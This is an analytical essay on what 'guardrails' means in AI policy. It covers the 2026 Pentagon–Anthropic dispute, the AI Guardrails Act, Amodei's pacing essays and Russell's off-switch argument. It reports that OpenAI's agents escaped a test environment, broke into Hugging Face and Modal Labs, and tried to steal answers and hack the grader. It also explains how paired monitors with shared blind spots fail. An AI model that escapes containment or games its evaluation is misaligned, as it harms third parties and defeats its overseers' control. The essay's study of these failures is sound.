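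The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not control military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told the company that the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February Trump denounced a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

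The Pentagon also denied wanting to do either of the things that Anthropic had ruled out. In a report carried by Newswav, a defence official wrote that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Anthropic's conditions could still have restricted it, because the parties did not mean the same thing by surveillance. If Amodei was right that the law had fallen behind, some lawful uses would still count as mass surveillance to Anthropic, and somebody had to decide those cases. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled Anthropic's leaders proposing in December that the department call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. The California court treated this as an offer of flexibility, though an officer in the middle of an operation might well see it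 as asking a supplier for permission.

### The designations and the courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. One defines such a risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the first designation in a federal court in San Francisco and the second in the appeals court in Washington, and the courts reached opposite results.

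On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. Much of her evidence came from the government's own conduct. Days before declaring the company a danger, Hegseth had threatened to treat it as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier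 "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk to national security, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters reported that he also pointed to the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

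Anthropic's two conditions were contract terms, which cannot make a model shut down, so Katsas's worry concerns a different mechanism from the one the parties had been negotiating. The worry has some basis, because Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and could in principle build limits into it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that the majority accepted the company's influence over its models as a security risk. According to the evidence before Lin, however, the Pentagon tests every new version before using it, and Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once it is installed. Every other AI supplier also trains its own models. Calling contract terms "guardrails" makes it easy to confuse them with limits built into the software, although nothing suggests that the word influenced the judges.

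Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) summarises her view that the 2018 law is aimed at suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate a product, and that its history concerns hostile states, whereas Anthropic was openly enforcing its own terms. The technology trade association CCIA also criticised the ruling, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), for widening what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

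On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had issued no further ruling by early December.

Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon, without waiting for the courts, had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. A presidential memo in June had also barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves. The memo addresses Katsas's worry about sudden shutdowns more directly than a blacklist does, and it applies to every supplier.

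Anthropic set this limit by contract to prevent unreliable weapons from killing people and to prevent surveillance that the law might not forbid. The Pentagon rejected the limit and then punished the company for insisting on it, which is different from a filter failing to block something.

### The AI Guardrails Act

Congress could set the limits on military AI itself, which would answer the objection that a private company should not decide what the military may do. Within two weeks of the designation, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported that Senator Adam Schiff was writing a bill to put limits like Anthropic's into law. On 17 March the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) announced another bill, the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Defense Department from letting autonomous weapons kill without a person's approval, using AI to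 spy on Americans, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

The bill is looser than that summary. As quoted in *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, it would prevent the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Pentagon policy has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, which helps explain why the department could insist it already complied. A law would still make a difference, because a defence secretary can rewrite Pentagon policy but not a statute.

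Some limits on military AI were then included in the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, Slotkin took this as a sign that both parties wanted "reasonable and not overly dictatorial limits". But the committee based its text on a different bill, by Senators Coons and Reed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, that text is less specific than the other Democratic proposals about domestic surveillance, an area where Amodei had argued that existing law fell short.

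## Warnings about loss of control, and the objection to the word

The Pentagon dispute was about what people might do with an AI model, but by September 2026 public debate had shifted to what AI systems might do without being asked. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up development of the next generation of AI, and that in July OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

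### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran a test in a locked environment to measure how well its agents could hack. The agents escaped to the open internet and broke into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their scores, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and told law enforcement before OpenAI had worked out that its own test was responsible. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training.

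According to Amodei, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Platformer, thought readers would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose". METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and published a 91-page report in August.

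The limit that failed was the locked environment OpenAI had set up to keep the agents away from real companies, and the first people to respond were the victims. Such containment is not one of the five mechanisms that people usually call guardrails. It restricts what a system can reach, regardless of the system's goal.

### What Amodei and Trump meant

Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly misaligned as this one, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The damage would keep growing, he wrote, "if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails". Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) combined the two claims, which made the botnet also seem to result from missing guardrails, whereas Amodei's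 essay ties them only to what might happen after it.

He didn't define the word there, but his plan suggests what he meant. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as banks sometimes do with regulators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step.

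The word has a clearer meaning in the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists "appropriate societal guardrails" separately from technical methods for shaping a model's behaviour and from safeguards against misuse. Guardrails here are what society imposes on AI companies, chiefly law. Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly a floor, which states could exceed. Lotz also reports that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that it planned to wait 14 days after training each model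 that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones. "Speed limit" describes that waiting period better than "guardrail" does, because a speed limit slows everyone down, including companies that are not about to do anything dangerous.

President Trump's position was less clear. *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported on 13 September that he was not against some guardrails. The next day he posted that the only "control or 'guardrails'" AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. The post, quoted in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026), continued, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" As evidence that this arrangement worked, Trump said that the administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

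Trump used "guardrails" to mean his own judgement. A president has power over AI companies, as the Pentagon dispute showed, but a company can't read a president's judgement in advance, and an auditor can't test it. Trump's use also reverses the older political one. Levitsky and Ziblatt used the word for norms that restrain powerful people, above all presidents, whereas Trump's post presents the president as the guardrail and mentions no restraint on him.

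In November he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails." Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, but worried that regulation would leave America in "a deep second position" while China, he said, had none. (China does regulate AI, as DeepSeek's refusals show.) This time the word seems to have meant regulation, provided that it didn't set America back much in the race. He named no measure, and Reuters noted that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept. Given Duster's report from the day before the post, his position may have changed less since September than the headlines suggest. But the government around him did shift somewhat. By the end of November, according to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence had called for steps similar to embedded evaluators across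 the industry.

### Jobs, copyright and catastrophe under one word

In her 2023 speech, von der Leyen presented one set of guardrails as an answer to both extinction and the ordinary harms covered by the AI Act. In 2026, a firm that tests political messages deliberately combined the two dangers.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The firm ran two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It concluded that there was "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" for all four groups. The script began with present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanization and privacy. It then covered, in order, the Hugging Face attack,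 people using AI to cause catastrophes or gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself. It ended with six government measures.

Engagious put familiar worries first because it expected them to earn the speaker enough credibility to introduce catastrophic ones. This wasn't enough in the first round, when the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei that were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with the story of Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard, and reported a "sizable persuasive effect".

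The size of the improvement is impossible to judge because Engagious published no scores or sample sizes, and it didn't name a sponsor. The improvement also may not be entirely due to Hugging Face. Among other changes, the second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanizes them. A focus group also can't show how many voters share its reactions.

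The six measures were federal testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress did not, and more say for citizens over data centres. Only the last directly addresses one of the present problems on the list. A kill switch would not help someone who has lost a job to AI, and a state safety law would help children only if it covered them. Still, participants in the first round supported the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so Engagious didn't need to frighten them into agreement.

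Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted government action grudgingly and were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" as a concept. Some liberals worried instead that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

Six months earlier, Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported on a poll about AI and copyright commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations. According to Jones, "AI guardrails" and copyright protection were among the most bipartisan issues in the country, and both were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology. The coalition's members have a stake in copyright, and Jones gives neither the questions nor the number of people polled. Without the questions, nobody can tell whether respondents were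 supporting labels on synthetic music, limits on weapons or something else. Broad support for "guardrails" isn't surprising, since most people can think of some limit on AI that they would like.

Neither study tested whether "guardrails" is more popular than "regulation". Engagious compared specific measures with regulation in general. A proper test would show two randomly chosen groups the same list of measures, headed "guardrails" for one group and "regulation" for the other, and compare their support. It is plausible that politicians choose the softer word because it polls better, but this evidence doesn't prove it.

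The meaning of "safety" has widened in much the same way. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from its engineering meaning, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. In discussions of AI, the word now also covers new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder ones, such as effects on mental wellbeing. They take no position on whether this is progress overall. Wider concepts can draw attention to suffering that people used to overlook, but they can also make severe cases seem trivial. "Guardrails" has both effects, and it adds a practical difficulty because it names a remedy, and the remedies for these harms have little in common. For example, a filter that blocks sexualised images would not have kept OpenAI's agents inside their test environment.

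### A barrier nobody can inspect

*AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, a paper introduced in the University of York's *New white paper* (2024), examines whether the common idea of guardrails is too simple. It also examines how safety engineering, which is used to design systems such as aircraft controls so that faults don't kill people, could help produce more specific and detailed ways of controlling AI's risks.

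The makers of a roadside barrier can crash cars into it to find out what it withstands. A language model accepts any text, so a test covers only a tiny part of its possible inputs, and nobody can say exactly how strong its guardrails are. For a similar reason, some staff at dxw thought companies should discuss an AI system's risks as they would those of any other software.

A roadside barrier is meant for drivers who hit it by accident, but many people who get past a chatbot's limits do so on purpose, with a jailbreak. They are more like people who climb over a railing at the edge of a cliff. That comparison understates the risk from AI in one way, because a climber mostly endangers himself, while someone who gets instructions for a weapon endangers other people.

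A model used to guard another of the same kind may share its blind spots and fail in the same cases. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it can remove most of the benefit of a second check.

Suppose that each of two checks misses 5% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 95% of whatever gets past the first, and the share that both miss is

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$$

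or 0.25%. If they fail on exactly the same requests, the second check catches nothing new and the pair misses 5%. Out of a million harmful requests, 2,500 get through in the first case and 50,000 in the second. Real pairs probably fall somewhere between. If the second check misses 40% of what the first one missed, the pair misses 2%, which is eight times the figure for independent checks.

A company that tests each check separately will not notice the difference, since each one catches 95% in every version of the example. It has to test the second check on the requests that got past the first. Checks are likely to miss the same requests in products like NVIDIA's toolkit, where the same language model may write a reply and then judge it. Checks of different kinds are more likely to fail independently. Koch's rule that a person must approve any purchase above 5,000 euros depends on a number,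 so a model's misreading of a sentence doesn't affect it. In the Hugging Face attack, a larger example, OpenAI's containment failed, but the defences of a different company, with its own staff and systems, worked.

### What the system is trying to do

A guardrail helps a driver who wants to stay on the road. Alignment researchers worry mainly about a system whose goals differ from its developers', and they think a stronger barrier would leave that problem unsolved. OpenAI's agents left their test environment deliberately, to get answers that would earn them a high score. Stronger containment might have stopped them that time, but they would still have been trying to get the answers.

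In his 2024 essay "Make AI safe or make safe AI?", the computer scientist Stuart Russell contrasts two approaches. The first is to build a capable system and then look for ways to restrain it, and the second is to design the system so that its safety follows from how it works. Most of what people call guardrails belongs to the first approach.

Russell's own proposal, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is a machine that aims to give people what they want but is uncertain what that is. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it gives an action an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it lets the owner veto the action, and the owner vetoes only the bad case, the expected value is 8. A machine that was certain the action was worth 10 would gain nothing by allowing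 a veto. The argument depends on the owner judging correctly and, above all, on the machine aiming to serve the owner's interests, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

Some alignment researchers also distinguish aligning a product from aligning a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A product is aligned well enough if it usually does what its users ask, and its developers can check that by watching it. They can't rely on this method with a system that understands the tests better than they do. An obedient assistant may also help somebody build a successor without its restraints. The worry grows if each model builds the next. If, for illustration, each generation had a 95% chance of passing on its good behaviour intact, the chance of that behaviour surviving 20 generations would be 0.95^20, or about 36%.

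That calculation assumes the odds never improve, but they might if better models are also better at alignment research. There is little evidence either way about systems that don't yet exist. Another reply is that a model need not prevent every dangerous use by itself, because governments could watch for dangerous AI projects much as they watch for nuclear weapons. That would be a guardrail in Amodei's sense, a limit society sets on the people who build AI.

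### The case for keeping the word

Few people object to the word itself. Some of dxw's staff do, and Coglianese and Crum reject it as a description of good regulation. The University of York suggests more mildly that the idea may be too simple. Others object to a method. Burt and colleagues complain that companies often treat added filters as the main safety mechanism when they should be a backup. They say companies do this because filters need no retraining, developers can update them separately, and one set will serve many products. But they don't object to calling the filters guardrails. Russell's distinction would also hold if everybody called filters something else. Even people who make the case about superintelligence use the word, for instance when they warn that guardrails may decay from one generation of AI to the next.

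Amodei is perhaps the best evidence that a person can use the guardrails metaphor and still see the alignment problem. His September essay is largely about what AI systems pursue, and he wants a slowdown to allow more time to study this. In his November essay, he says control of a model depends on how carefully its makers train it, how well they can see its internal workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He presents guardrails as an addition to that work, not as a substitute.

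Some people who fear that alignment research hastens dangerous AI also argue for guardrails. Training a model to pursue its user's goals makes it more useful, which attracts customers and investment. Shutdown mechanisms, tests for dangerous capabilities and incident reports make disaster less likely without making the model much more useful. So anyone who mainly wants to avoid disaster, and can wait for the benefits, might do better to work on guardrails. In practice, the distinction between alignment and guardrails is less clear. Refusal training uses many of the same techniques as training for helpfulness, and Burt and colleagues describe filters as what lets teams release a powerful model quickly. A sufficiently capable system might also get around either kind of protection.

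Staff at dxw did not settle whether to drop the word, but agreed that clients should understand AI's limitations and possible harms, whatever the controls are called. In practice that means asking what each control does, a useful question about Amodei's proposals. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help to assess its models. Like the detective rules in Amazon's cloud service, they would reveal a problem but not stop it. The 14-day wait does stop something, but only for two weeks and only at a company that chooses to observe it. Trump's remark in November is harder to assess because he has not said which controls he wouldn't mind.
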